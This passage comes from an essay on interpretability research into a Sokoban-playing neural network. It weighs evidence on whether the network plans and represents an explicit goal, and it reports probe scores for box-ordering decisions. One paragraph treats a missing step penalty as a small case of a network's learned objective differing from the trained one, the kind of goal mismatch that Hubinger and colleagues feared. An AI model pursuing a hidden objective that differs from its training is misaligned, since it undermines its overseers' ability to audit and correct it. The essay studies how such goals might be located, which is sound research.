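The requirement of an explicit objective is the weakest point. Some channels mark the targets, and the kernels build routes that end there, so "connect boxes to targets" describes what the process achieves. But the definition requires the system to represent an objective and use it to score its options, and a process can reliably produce a result without representing it. For example, the researchers say the preference for short routes exists purely in the kernels, as a consequence of how routes grow. The network does not judge finished plans by their length.

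The researchers regard the missing step penalty as a benign difference between the network's objective and the one training rewarded. This would be a small example of the mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues feared. But it appeared only after the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, and in ordinary play the two objectives would seldom lead to different choices. The result is equally consistent with a network that has the right goal and uses a shortcut to reach it.

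Editing the goal would test the claim more directly than editing the route. Researchers could write a false target into the channels that mark targets, without changing the board, the kernels or the existing routes. If the network then built routes to the false target, backed out of dead ends and chose among alternatives as usual, its planning would depend on a representation of the goal that people can locate and change. The board picture would work against this edit because it would still show the real targets.

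The researchers hope their methods will eventually help people find, audit and correct the goals of language-model agents, if such agents search internally. That would require reading an agent's objective as well as its plan, and the Sokoban network provides much better evidence of a readable plan than of a readable objective.

### Choices that remain unexplained

The largest gap in every account of this network is how it orders the boxes. In difficult levels, finding a route for each box is often easier than choosing which box to move first, and solving the level depends on that choice. The researchers still cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another.

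The next-box and next-target probes from the 2024 study bear on such decisions. Their scores use the same measures as those for the direction probes:

| Probe | F1 score | Average causal effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next box to be pushed | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to be filled | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The low causal effects suggest that the cause of the decision is somewhere else. This matters for the dispute because a search over complete solutions would have to compare different orders for the boxes, while the mechanisms identified so far choose between routes for a single box. The network may compare orders in a part that researchers have not understood, or it may never compare them, so that the order depends on which routes are ready.

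The network's sensitivity to small, seemingly irrelevant changes in a level raises a similar problem. A race between routes could produce this sensitivity, since a small difference near the start may decide which route is completed first. The researchers do not offer this explanation and list the sensitivity among the behaviours they cannot explain.

The 21 unlabelled channels, which the researchers call "heuristics", could still contain the comparison of whole plans that the 2024 study failed to find. The researchers are confident that these channels affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels, several of which predict the next action with an AUC above 99%. The high AUC shows that the decision has reached the path channels by the time the agent moves, but not what contributed to it beforehand.
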